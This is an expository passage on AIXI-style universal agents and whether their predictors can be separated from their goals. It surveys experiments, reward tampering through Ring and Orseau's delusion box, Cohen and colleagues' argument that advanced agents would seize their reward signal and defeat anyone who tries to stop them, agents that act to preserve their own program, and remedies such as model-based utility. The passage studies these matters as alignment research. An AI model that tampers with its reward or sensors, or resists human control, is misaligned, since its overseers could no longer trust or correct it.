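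The planner uses the predictor as a simulator. Before each action, it samples 500 possible futures rather than searching every branch, favoring actions that have done well in earlier samples or that it has rarely tried. It then estimates each action's value from the rewards in these samples. In the tests, it looked 2 to 12 steps ahead.

Veness and colleagues tested the program on nine problems, including Tiger, several small mazes, noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, poker with a three-card pack, and Pac-Man. The Pac-Man player could not see the whole maze. It received a reward of 10 for each food pellet and 100 for clearing them all, and it lost 1 for each move, 10 for running into a wall and 50 when a ghost caught it. According to Hutter, the same agent learned noughts and crosses, the simplified poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without knowing the rules.

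These tests resemble AIXI's version of the red and blue example. The program always maximises reward, and it pursues gold in one problem and food pellets in another because its predictor has learned that they lead to reward. However, the program differed slightly between problems, because Veness and colleagues chose the number of past bits, the search depth and the amount of exploration separately for each one.

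In theory, AIXI gathers information whenever doing so would raise its expected reward. But a short search can miss the benefit, as it does in the Tiger example with only two steps of lookahead. Veness and colleagues therefore added exploration separately from the predictor and the reward. They made the program take random actions during training, less often as time went on, and turned these off when they measured its performance.

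### Gridworld experiments

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes experiments with agents that differed in their utility functions. Each agent started in the top left corner of a maze on a 10 by 10 grid. At each step, it could move in one of four directions or stand still, and it observed only whether each of the four neighbouring tiles was a wall. The reward was −1 for walking over an empty tile and −10 for bumping into a wall. One tile contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with a probability of 0.75 at each step, so an agent that stayed there would collect 75 per step on average.

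The agents could use either of two predictors, both much simpler than the universal mixture. One was given the maze's layout and had to learn only where the dispenser was, so it had at most 100 hypotheses. The other learned about each tile separately and also had to learn where the walls were. The planner was the same type as in MC-AIXI-CTW, taking 600 samples per action and planning six steps ahead. Aslanides and colleagues averaged each agent's results over 50 runs.

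One study compared an agent that maximised reward with three knowledge-seeking agents that differed from it only in their utility functions. KL-KSA's utility was its information gain, meaning the fall in its uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA had utility functions that favoured percepts to which the predictor had given a low probability.

The agents' different goals were obvious in their behaviour. On average, the reward-maximising agent mostly stopped exploring after about 150 steps. Aslanides and colleagues show one run in which KL-KSA, using the predictor that learned each tile separately, found the dispenser early but ignored it and kept exploring. By step 440 it had discovered over 90% of the maze.

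The dispenser looked like any empty tile, so an agent could recognise it only by the reward. KL-KSA also received the reward and used it as evidence about the map, but it gained no utility from the reward itself. Both kinds of agent could therefore learn which tile gave reward, but only the agent that gained utility from reward had a reason to stay there.

When the predictor included the maze layout, Square-KSA and Shannon-KSA also stayed at the dispenser once they found it. They sought out whatever was hard to predict, and the dispenser's random payouts were the only unpredictable thing left in the maze. After finding the dispenser, KL-KSA had nothing more to learn and wandered at random.

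Changing the utility function still required other adjustments. The planner needs the lowest and highest values it might encounter to weigh promising actions against untried ones. The environment supplied this range for rewards, but the knowledge-seeking agents had to calculate it themselves. Because Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper limit, someone had to choose one arbitrarily.

Planning also limited what the agents could do with their knowledge. The reward-maximising agent did worse when the dispenser gave a reward every time than when it gave one 75% of the time. If the dispenser always gives a reward, the agent can rule out a tile after one visit, so it eliminates hypotheses faster. Aslanides and colleagues explain that this made planning difficult with such a short search. An agent that has ruled out every tile within six steps can find no plan that leads to a reward.

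*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis on the software for these experiments, describes an even clearer case. The agent started with the maze's layout and the dispenser's location but not its own position, which it could soon infer from the walls around it. If the dispenser was beyond the range of its search, the agent could not find it and performed very badly. Only its planning was inadequate, since it had a fixed goal and all the information it needed.

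These mazes are tiny, and the predictors had much knowledge about them built in. So the experiments show that the same predictor and planner can serve different goals in a small program, but they provide no evidence that this would work at a larger scale.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, write that practical algorithms based on AIXI that scale up are still "elusive". Restricting the hypotheses to programs that run fast makes an AIXI-like agent computable but still impractical. Most of the later progress they report is theoretical. Meulemans and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to agents that are part of their environment and share it with other such agents. Genewein and colleagues also credit Catt and colleagues (2023) and Kim and Lee (2026) with showing that the predictor could, in principle, do most of AIXI's work, so that an agent would have much less need for the separate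 search that MC-AIXI-CTW and the gridworld agents relied on.

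## Which goals can take the place of the reward

Suppose a company wants an agent to make paperclips. It could install a device that sends the agent a reward for each one. It could instead give the agent a utility function over histories, such as one that counts the paperclips in the agent's camera images, or a utility function over states of the world, which counts the paperclips that exist whether or not a camera shows them. Only the last is literally the goal of making paperclips. AIXI's formula already includes a reward, but using either kind of utility function requires changing the formula and may also require changing the predictor.

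### A reward for each paperclip

Many reinforcement learning researchers accept the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals amount to maximising a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this hypothesis among three dogmas that have shaped the field.

In the paperclip factory, a camera might watch a tray, and a program might send a reward of 1 whenever a new paperclip appears in the image. AIXI can use this signal without any changes, but it maximises the reward it receives and makes paperclips only as long as that is the best way to increase the reward. This objection led Armstrong to replace "utility function" with "reward signal" in his argument. Arbital's *Environmental goals* makes the same point about an agent whose designers reward it for putting an apricot on a plate. The designers intend a real apricot to be the only way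 to produce the right percept, but a sufficiently capable agent would have other ways to produce it.

Ring and Orseau model these other options as a "delusion box", a device between the environment and the agent's senses. Each action has two parts. One goes to the environment, and the other is a program that the box applies to the environment's output before the agent receives it. At first the box leaves the output unchanged. The agent has to discover by exploring that its actions have two parts.

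An agent that maximises reward would program the box to report the highest possible reward, 1, at every step. Suppose honest work in the factory earns 0.6 per step on average, and let *p* be the probability the agent gives to the existence of a delusion box. If the agent tries to use the box, its expected reward per step is at least *p*. If it doesn't, its expected reward is at most 0.6*p* + (1 − *p*), because it can't earn more than 1 even in a world without a box. Using the box is better once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 0.71. Exploration can bring *p* as close to 1 as necessary, so the agent eventually uses the box instead of working.

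Such an agent can still see the world accurately, since it has to replace only the reward part of its percept. Seeing accurately matters if something could damage the agent. AIXI in its original form is what *Embedded Agency* calls a "dualistic" agent, which exists outside its environment, so nothing in the environment can alter its program. Ring and Orseau also consider agents whose program the environment can read and change. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to preserve its own program, because the box provides the maximum reward for as long as the program survives. If so, a reward for paperclips and a reward for clean floors would lead to the same behaviour.

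### The event and the signal

The delusion box shows that an agent would tamper with its reward once it knew how. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that the problem begins earlier, with what an agent can learn about its goal from rewards. When people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied with something, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

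Cohen and Hutter give an example in an article that The Decoder republished. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. Two hypotheses fit the agent's data equally well: that the reward equals the number on the box, and that it equals the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by holding a paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. No test can refute the hypothesis about the camera, because the agent only ever receives what the camera reads. So even a perfect measure of what people want would not solve the problem.

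In the factory, "paperclips bring reward" and "images of paperclips bring reward" agree until the agent shows the camera a photograph of a paperclip.

*Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a Hear This Idea podcast interview, sets out six assumptions behind the argument. The agent has to be at least as good as people at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. It has to plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes running an experiment when the result is likely to be worth the resources it takes. It must not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the event over the signal, and experiments must take few resources. Under these four assumptions, an advanced agent would test the two hypotheses and end up pursuing the signal. The other two assumptions, which concern the danger to people, are that there is some way to seize lasting control over the signal and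 that a sufficiently advanced agent would defeat anyone who tried to stop it.

AIXI satisfies the assumptions about hypotheses and planning by definition. Whether it runs the test depends on its prior, how much reward it would lose by testing, and how far ahead it looks. Suppose the hypothesis about images takes 10 bits more to write down than the one about paperclips, so it starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. If the hypothesis about images is true, the photograph raises the agent's reward from 0.6 to 1 per step, a gain of 400,000 over a million steps. The probability that it is true is roughly one in a thousand, so the expected gain is about 390, and the agent should run a test that loses it one unit of reward. If the difference is 30 bits, the expected gain is only about 0.0004 and the test isn't worthwhile. The same is true with a difference of 10 bits if the agent looks only five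 steps ahead.

Cohen accepts both kinds of exception. A chess program would probably never test its reward, because the hypothesis "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than one about a computer on Earth that registers the result of a game. He also agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would have no reason to tamper, though he is nervous about how far ahead an agent could safely look.

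One of the interviewers suggested that designers could put sheets of paper in front of the camera during training and tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would have to tell it through some signal, such as a button. The hypothesis "reward is what the camera sees while nobody presses the button" would then fit all the data. It is a little longer, and he thought that enough such additions might create a strong bias against it. Relying on this remedy would weaken the separation of prediction from reward, because the designer would be using the prior to determine which goal the agent pursued, and the prior was supposed to contain no goal.

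Another objection, made by the researcher Alex Turner among others, is that trained agents don't try to get reward. On this view, training resembles breeding from the best dog in each litter, which produces dogs that perform well but never learned that anyone was selecting them. Similarly, humans evolved through selection for reproductive success, but many people don't pursue it. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can't test its products in imagined circumstances, whereas a learning algorithm with a model of the world can. He also argues that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing, and that it could tamper with this observation. The objection may well hold for some trained systems, but it doesn't apply to AIXI, because AIXI's formula explicitly maximises reward.

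Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, propose a partial remedy. A standard agent has an incentive to rewrite the function that calculates its reward. Their agent instead judges each plan by its current reward function, so it has nothing to gain from installing a more generous one. But a function that counts paperclips in images would still give a high value to a plan to photograph a paperclip. The design does put the standard of success inside the agent, where a utility function belongs, rather than in the incoming percept.

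### A utility function over histories

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define a version of AIXI that maximises a utility function instead of a sum of rewards. The function *u* assigns a number, zero or greater, to each complete history of actions and percepts. The percepts no longer need to include a reward. For each policy π, the universal mixture gives a probability distribution over the histories that could result, and the value of the policy is the expected utility:

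*V*(π) = E[*u*(*h*)]

Utility-based AIXI follows a policy π that maximizes *V*(π). The original AIXI is the special case in which *u* is the sum of the rewards in the history. *u* must also be defined for histories that end, because some hypotheses stop predicting.

Using a utility function in place of the reward leaves the prior unchanged, so a designer can replace one utility function with another without changing the predictor. This is the cleanest version of the separation between prediction and goals. Utility functions may also express goals that rewards can't. Wyeth and Hutter note that theorems which turn preferences into a sum of rewards typically assume that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. AIXI's setting doesn't make this assumption.

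Several people had proposed parts of this earlier. According to Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) gave the agent a pool of possible utility functions and let it learn from its history which to weight most heavily. Wyeth and Hutter cite Alex Mennen's utility-maximising variant of AIXI and another proposal by Hibbard, both from 2012. They also credit Orseau, whose general framework for universal agents suggested a wide class of utility functions without developing it rigorously. Wyeth and Hutter define such a class precisely and prove that a best policy exists for every function in it.

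The proof requires *u* to be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of an infinite history determines the history's utility to any desired precision. More exactly, among all the infinite histories that share the first *n* steps of a given history, the highest and lowest utilities must both approach the given history's utility as *n* grows.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example of a discontinuous utility function for which no policy is best. The agent's utility is 1 − 1/*t* if it first presses a button at step *t*, and 0 if it never presses. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9, and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Pressing one step later always gives more, so no policy is best. Continuity fails at the history in which the agent waits forever, because after any number of steps spent waiting, the utility could still turn out to be 0 or arbitrarily close to 1.

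Discounting gives the example a best policy. If a payoff at step *t* is multiplied by 2^(−*t*), pressing at step 2 is worth 1/2 × 1/4, or 0.125, and pressing at step 3 is worth 2/3 × 1/8, or about 0.083. The best policy is to press at step 2. A fixed lifespan, as in Hutter's original formula, would also work, because the agent could press at the last step.

Continuity guarantees a best policy because the agent has finitely many actions and percepts at each step. For any tolerance, say 0.001, there is a number of steps after which nothing can change the utility by more than that. There are only finitely many ways to act up to that point, so one of them is at least as good as the rest. Repeating this with smaller and smaller tolerances leads to a policy that no other policy beats. A best policy can also exist without continuity. If pressing the button gave a utility of 1 no matter when the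 agent did it, the utility function would still be discontinuous, but pressing immediately would be a best policy.

The condition excludes the most natural reading of the paperclip goal, "as many paperclips as possible, ever", which has no upper limit and is not continuous. An agent with this goal could have the same trouble as the agent with the button, because it might always gain by spending one more step on building machines before making paperclips. A function that adds 2^(−*t*) for a paperclip at step *t* is continuous, but under it each paperclip counts half as much as one made a step earlier. The restriction does little harm to the orthogonality thesis, however. In the button example, an agent that presses at step 1,000 is within 0.001 of anything any policy could achieve, and one could still call it highly intelligent.

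A utility function over histories does not by itself prevent tampering. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has such a function, in which each step of delay halves the value of success, and it also uses the delusion box. If the agent could fake the right observations in 3 steps but would need 10 to get them without the box, it uses the box as soon as the probability that the box exists exceeds 2^(3−10), or 1/128. Unlike the reward-maximising agent, it has to replace its observations of the world with false ones, so it can no longer observe the world.

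Histories include the agent's own actions, so a designer who knew in advance which actions program the delusion box could assign a utility of 0 to every history in which the agent takes them. In an unknown environment, nobody knows in advance which actions those are.

### Looking for paperclips in a program

The obvious replacement for the reward, a utility function that counts paperclips in the world, is difficult to define for AIXI because of how its predictor works. Each of the predictor's hypotheses is a program that turns actions into percepts, and its internal calculations can take any form. One program might track every atom in the factory, another might calculate a quantum state without representing atoms, and a third might model only the machine, the tray and the camera. All three could predict the same images. To count paperclips, the utility function would need a way to locate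 them in each program, and the third has no record of the paperclips that roll under the machine.

Red and blue caused no such difficulty for the agent with two buttons, because the colour was part of its percept.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes the problem as it arises when an agent changes its mind about what the world consists of. An ontology is the set of states and objects that a model of the world uses. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and its utility function no longer applies to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. He notes that AIXI avoids it, because the set of possible percepts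 stays the same whatever the agent believes. He finds this unsatisfactory, since designers care about changes in the world and a reward is only a proxy for them.

De Blanc proposes translating the utility function from the old model to the new one. Let *U* be the utility function on the old states, and let φ map each new state to a probability distribution over the old states it might correspond to. The utility of a new state is then the expected value of *U* under that distribution. De Blanc looks for φ, and a second map in the opposite direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model. The sensory predictions should match too. He measures the mismatches with the same kind of divergence that appears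 in Solomonoff's convergence bound and searches for the maps that minimise the total.

He tested the method on an agent that can move left or right and believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. A simple search found several different solutions, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs:

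| Cell in the new corridor | Corresponding cell in the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The right end therefore keeps its utility of 1, and every other cell gets 0, as one would hope. For a less convenient goal, such as standing in the third of four cells, the table gives a new utility of 1 in the fourth cell and about 0.5 in the middle one. This is a reasonable compromise, but it may not be what the designers meant.

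De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions never change. It also needs a first model in which someone has defined the goal. AIXI has no first model, because it considers all its programs from the start. AIXI's designer would have to define paperclips in one model and then translate the definition into every other program before turning the agent on. De Blanc suggests doing this for a family of models that a programmer can describe concisely, a far smaller set than all programs.

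### Model-based utility functions

In Hibbard's proposal, the agent first learns a model of its environment and then calculates utility from the model. The designer can't know what the model will look like, so they first write the utility function as a specification, which an algorithm later matches to something in the model. If the utility function is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the specification might include photographs of John Smith and a textual description, and the algorithm would have to find the part of the model that represents him and his health.

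The agent doesn't observe the model's internal states directly, so it has to estimate them. If *q* is the model, *h* the history so far and *z* a possible sequence of internal states, the utility of the history is

*u*(*h*) = Σ(*z*) *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u*_q(*h*, *z*)

The formula averages the utility of each possible sequence of states, weighted by its probability given the history, so the result is still a function of the history. A goal about the world can therefore become a utility function over histories, as long as someone can say what the goal refers to in the model.

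This kind of function can remove the incentive for self-deception. In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent has a sensor that shows a true-or-false variable in its environment, which takes a new random value every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its previous action matches the current value. If it watches the variable, it can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. It can also override its sensor with any value, but then it loses track of the variable and its average falls to 0.5. If its utility had referred to the sensor's reading instead, it could have made the reading match its action every time and scored 1.

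The same reasoning applies to the factory. Suppose running the machine produces a paperclip with probability 0.6, and the machine is idle while the agent shows the camera a photograph.

| What the agent maximises | Expected value of running the machine | Expected value of showing a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Reward when the camera registers a paperclip | 0.6 | 1 |
| Number of images with a new paperclip | 0.6 | 1 |
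| Estimated number of new paperclips | 0.6 | 0 |

The estimate in the last row uses the whole history, including the agent's own actions, so an agent that has just held up a photograph has no reason to take the image as evidence of a paperclip. More generally, the agent's present estimate of what a plan will achieve equals the probability-weighted average of the estimates it might have later if it follows the plan. So a plan that only alters the evidence can't raise the agent's expected utility. This depends on the agent understanding its sensors. If its model wrongly treats photographs as paperclips, it will take photographs believing that it is making paperclips.

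Hibbard also considers an agent that could rewrite its utility function to make success easier. He proves that the agent won't do so if it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement by its current utility function, and if the environment can't read or alter its program.

Hibbard presents his two examples as demonstrations, not as proof that agents of this kind never deceive themselves. The agents use only the most probable model instead of AIXI's mixture. No known method finds that model in general, so a practical agent would have to approximate it. As the agent learns more, a different model may become the most probable, and the algorithm then has to match the specification to the new model. Hibbard allows for this but doesn't explain how to make sure the goal stays the same, which is the problem de Blanc tried to solve.

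The largest gap is in matching the specification to the learned model. In Hibbard's other example, the specification "the environment variable that is not observed" works only because the learned model has exactly one such variable. Hibbard therefore distinguishes three situations. In chess, the designer knows the environment completely and can define the goal directly. In the physical world, the designer knows enough to write specifications that will probably match something. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible. AIXI is meant for any computable environment, and in some of these a specification of paperclips would match nothing.

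Prediction is therefore only partly separate from goals about the world. A designer can define the predictor without reference to a goal such as making paperclips, but has to define the goal in terms of the predictor's models. Replacing the predictor may then mean redefining the goal.

### What an "arbitrary goal" can be

The designer of a reward-based agent can connect any measuring device to the reward channel, but the agent's final goal is always the sum of its rewards. The goal is therefore arbitrary only in the choice of device, and that choice stops affecting what the agent does once the agent can control the channel.

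Utility-based AIXI can replace the reward with any continuous function of the history. These functions outnumber the programs that could calculate them, so nobody could write down most of the goals in this class. The class includes counting paperclips in images, as well as absurd goals such as alternating between two actions forever, with later steps counting for less. It leaves out some goals that depend on the infinite future, and every goal in it depends only on what the agent receives and does.

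A goal about the world requires both a function over states and a rule for identifying those states in every hypothesis. A designer would need to know this rule to build an agent that makes paperclips, but the existence claim in the orthogonality thesis requires only that the rule exist. If it does, the estimated number of new paperclips at each step, suitably discounted, is a continuous function of the history, so it has a best policy by Wyeth and Hutter's theorem. An agent that pursues real paperclips with ideal intelligence would then exist in the extreme theoretical case.

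Such a rule exists only if, for each program, there is a fact about how many paperclips its world contains. This seems plausible for a program that simulates a factory in detail, but much less clear for one that only looks up the next image in a long table. A designer could stipulate that the world of such a program contains no paperclips, or that it contains as many as the images show. The agent could act differently depending on which stipulation the designer chose, and the ordinary meaning of "paperclip" doesn't settle which one is correct.

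## Different pairs of beliefs and goals that give the same behaviour

An agent's designer knows which part holds the beliefs and which holds the goal. Someone who can only watch the agent has to infer both from its actions, and usually more than one pair of beliefs and goals fits. In that case, the split between beliefs and goals is part of how someone described the agent, and an observer can't recover it from the agent's behaviour.

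### Rescaling probabilities and utilities

Suppose a street trader has to choose between selling umbrellas and ice cream tomorrow. He thinks rain and sun are equally likely. Umbrellas are worth 10 to him in the rain and nothing in the sun, while ice cream is worth 8 in the sun and nothing in the rain. The expected values are 5 and 4, so he chooses umbrellas. A second trader thinks rain is much more likely and values the goods differently, but her expected values are the same, so she chooses umbrellas too.

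| Trader | Probability of rain | Umbrellas in rain | Ice cream in sun | Expected value of umbrellas | Expected value of ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Second | 0.8 | 6.25 | 20 | 5 | 4 |

An expected value is a sum of probabilities multiplied by utilities, so one can raise a probability and lower the matching utilities without changing the result. If *p*(*s*) is the old probability of state *s* and *p*′(*s*) is the new one, the new utility of option *x* in that state is

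*u*′(*x*, *s*) = *u*(*x*, *s*) × *p*(*s*)/*p*′(*s*)

Here this means multiplying every utility in the rain by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and every utility in the sun by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The method works for any option. Suppose sandwiches are worth 6 to the first trader in any weather. They are then worth 3.75 in the rain and 15 in the sun to the second trader, and both traders calculate an expected value of 6. The method works as long as neither trader rules out a state that the other thinks possible.

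Watching the traders learn doesn't help tell them apart either. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain before 90% of rainy days and 30% of sunny days. After a forecast of rain, the first trader's probability of rain rises to 0.75 and the second's to about 0.92. Umbrellas and ice cream are then worth 7.5 and 2 to the first trader, and about 5.8 and 1.5 to the second. Umbrellas are worth 3.75 times as much as ice cream to both, so both choose umbrellas. After a forecast of sun, both would switch to ice cream.

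The same thing can happen with an agent that has AIXI's predictor and a utility function over histories. In the earlier example with two buttons, the agent gave a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that the left button turns on the red light, and it valued red at 1 and blue at 0. An agent that gave each hypothesis a probability of 0.5 would still press left if it valued red at 1.6 after pressing left and at 0.4 after pressing right. Its utility function can depend on which button it pressed because a history includes actions. If the agent has a fixed lifespan, one can replace any universal mixture ξ with another, ξ′, without changing the agent's behaviour, by multiplying the utility of each complete history by ξ/ξ′, the ratio of the probabilities they give to its percepts.

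In AIXI's original formula, the utility of a history is the sum of its rewards, so a reward of 1 counts the same whichever button produced it. An observer who knew this could reject the second description of the agent, but would have to learn it from the formula rather than from the agent's behaviour.

### State-independent utility

The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if they had one particular probability distribution and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. He excluded rescaled pairs by assuming state-independence, meaning that an outcome has the same utility in every state. If the traders would take £10 for the umbrellas or £8 for the ice cream, the first trader's utilities equal the amounts in pounds. For the second trader, a pound would need a utility of 0.625 in the rain and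 2.5 in the sun, which state-independence rules out.

State-independent utility is an assumption that behaviour can't confirm. An observer could check one of Savage's conditions, that a person ranks outcomes in the same order in every state. Both traders meet it, since each prefers £10 to £8 in any weather. But the observer can't check whether £10 in the rain is worth as much to a trader as £10 in the sun. Savage's theorem shows that only one probability distribution fits the preferences if utility is state-independent, but it doesn't show that anyone's utility is state-independent.

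The assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state is probably false in some cases. Suppose someone whose brother is about to have an operation can choose between £100 if he survives and £100 if he dies. They may choose the first because they think he will probably survive, or because money would mean little to them while grieving. One could treat "£100 while grieving" and "£100 while relieved" as different outcomes, but then neither outcome occurs in both states, so the assumption no longer helps to separate the person's beliefs from their goals.

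A related problem arises in the decision theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms. Jeffrey doesn't separate states from outcomes. He assigns both a probability and a desirability to each proposition, and the desirability of "A or B" is the average of the two desirabilities, weighted by probability (if A and B can't both be true). Two different assignments can rank all propositions in the same order:

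| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | Alternative probability | Alternative desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year goes well | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 |
| The year is average | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The year goes badly | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |

In both assignments, for example, "the year goes well or badly" has a desirability of 0, the same as an average year. The alternative assignment multiplies each probability by 1 + *cV*, where *V* is the old desirability and *c* is 1/2, and divides each desirability by the same factor. This allows less freedom than the traders' case, because one number, *c*, determines all the changes. Even so, a good year is more likely than a bad one in only one of the two assignments. The probabilities are unique only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, and AIXI's rewards usually have both.

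### The dogmatic prior

An observer who knows that an agent maximises reward and has a universal prior may still be unable to predict its behaviour without knowing its reference machine. For Solomonoff induction, changing the machine alters the bound on errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's behaviour has no similar guarantee. For any computable policy and any positive threshold, however small, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow the policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above the threshold.

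Leike and Hutter assume that every reward is between 0 and 1. They express the value of a policy as a weighted average of its future rewards, so the value is also between 0 and 1. For example, a policy π might make a robot vacuum cleaner circle the same rug forever. Circling earns an average reward of 0.3, but the robot could earn 1 in the next room.

To make AIXI follow π, they construct a hypothesis ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν gives every percept the same probability as the ordinary universal mixture ξ does. As soon as the agent does anything else, ν predicts blank observations and a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. They then combine the two:

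ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Here ε is the threshold. The new mixture ξ′ still gives some weight to every hypothesis in ξ, so it counts as universal.

If the robot keeps circling, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards, so the policy has the same value as under ξ. If the robot leaves the rug, ν predicts a reward of 0 and ξ predicts at most 1. The posterior of the ξ part is then (ε/2)/(½ + ε/2) = ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.091 with a threshold of ε = 0.1. Leaving the rug is therefore worth at most 0.091 to the robot. Circling is worth 0.3, so the robot keeps circling, even though the next room would actually give it a reward of 1.

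No data that the robot gathers while circling can correct this, because ν and ξ make identical predictions about every percept on the rug. After a million circuits, the posterior of ν is still 10/11. The robot predicts its percepts as well as it would with the ordinary mixture, and its estimate of the reward from circling approaches the true value. Its only error is in its beliefs about what would happen if it stopped circling.

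The robot may leave if its expected reward from circling falls below the threshold, for instance because the rug has no dirt left. The first reward it received after leaving would permanently refute ν.

Leike and Hutter also consider a task that gives the agent a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A policy that gets only every third bit right earns 1/3 on average. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI follows this policy, although it could earn 1/2 by guessing at random. An agent that cares only about its next reward would depart from this policy, because it has nothing to lose by guessing differently whenever it expects the policy's next guess to be wrong.

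In this proof, ν imitates the mixture, so it has to be on the list of hypotheses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adapts the proof to sets of environments that don't include the mixture. It gives each environment a companion that behaves identically until the agent departs from the policy and then sends the agent to hell. The companion has a much higher weight than the original.

### A false fear or an unusual goal

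The circling robot has an ordinary goal and a strange belief, but a robot with ordinary beliefs and a strange goal could behave in exactly the same way. Suppose this second robot predicts with the mixture ξ, and its utility function counts rewards in full while it circles the rug, but at one eleventh of their value from the moment it does anything else.

The first robot thinks that leaving has a 10 in 11 chance of earning nothing and a 1 in 11 chance of earning what ξ predicts. The second is sure that leaving would earn what ξ predicts, but it cares only one eleventh as much about those rewards. The two robots therefore agree on the value of staying and on the value of every plan that involves leaving.

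Forcing them off the rug wouldn't reveal the difference either. Hell gives a reward of 0 whatever the robot does there, so the first robot's choice between actions depends only on ξ. The second robot divides every reward by 11, which doesn't change which action is best. Except possibly when actions tie, the two robots would make the same choices after any history.

### Agents with a fixed lifespan

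With a fixed lifespan, every policy is the best one under some universal prior. Leike and Hutter derive this from the dogmatic prior. A finite number of steps allows only finitely many histories, so a program can store any policy in a table. The expected reward under the ordinary mixture is also above zero after each of these histories, because the mixture includes programs in which rewards will soon arrive. If the dogmatic prior's threshold is set below the lowest of these expected rewards, AIXI never has a reason to abandon the policy.

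An observer with a complete record of such an agent's life could therefore explain all its behaviour by a desire for reward and an unusual prior. The observer could also explain it by the ordinary prior and a utility function that assigns 1 to any history in which the agent follows the policy and 0 to any other history.

Leike and Hutter's indifference prior is a universal prior under which every policy is equally good. Suppose the agent has two buttons and will live for *m* steps. The prior is defined by a reference machine on which every program begins with *m* extra bits, one for each step. The rest of the program receives the button the agent pressed if the bit for that step is 0, and the other button if it is 1.

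All sequences of extra bits have equal weight, so the agent thinks each press is equally likely to count as left or as right. It can't learn from earlier presses how the next one will count, because each step has its own bit. It therefore expects the same percepts and reward whichever button it presses.

Both priors rely on reference machines that Leike and Hutter call unnatural. The shortest program on the indifference machine is longer than *m* bits, and the proof fails if the agent lives for more than *m* steps. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter report that Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily machines can simulate one another, but the probability distribution he needed does not exist.

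One could also require a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard one, though someone would still have to choose the standard machine. This requirement wouldn't exclude every dogmatic prior. By Leike and Hutter's count, with a threshold of 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs only 4 extra bits to run the original machine's programs. A translator in the other direction has to describe the original machine, the policy and the threshold, but it can also be short, since a policy such as "always turn left" takes few bits to describe.

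### Bennett's argument from embodiment

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett (2025), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, uses AIXI's dependence on its reference machine to argue that the orthogonality thesis is false. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What a piece of software does depends on whatever interprets it.
2. The reference machine interprets AIXI's programs, so it is a form of body. A different machine can make AIXI behave arbitrarily well or badly.
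3. The same is true of all agents, so intelligence depends on embodiment.
4. Every body is biased towards some goals over others.
5. Intelligence and goals are therefore not independent.

Bennett (2023) had already criticised what he calls "computational dualism", which treats software as a mind separate from its hardware. His doctoral thesis illustrates the first premise with programming languages. A language with a built-in function for Fibonacci numbers can print the first 100 in one short line, but other languages need a much longer program.

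The thesis also contains a formal version of the argument. Bennett (2025), in *How to Build Conscious Machines*, writes *f*₁ for the software, *f*₂ for the body and *f*₃ for the environment. The body turns software into behaviour, and the environment assigns 1 to behaviour that achieves the goal and 0 to behaviour that doesn't. The agent succeeds if

*f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)) = 1

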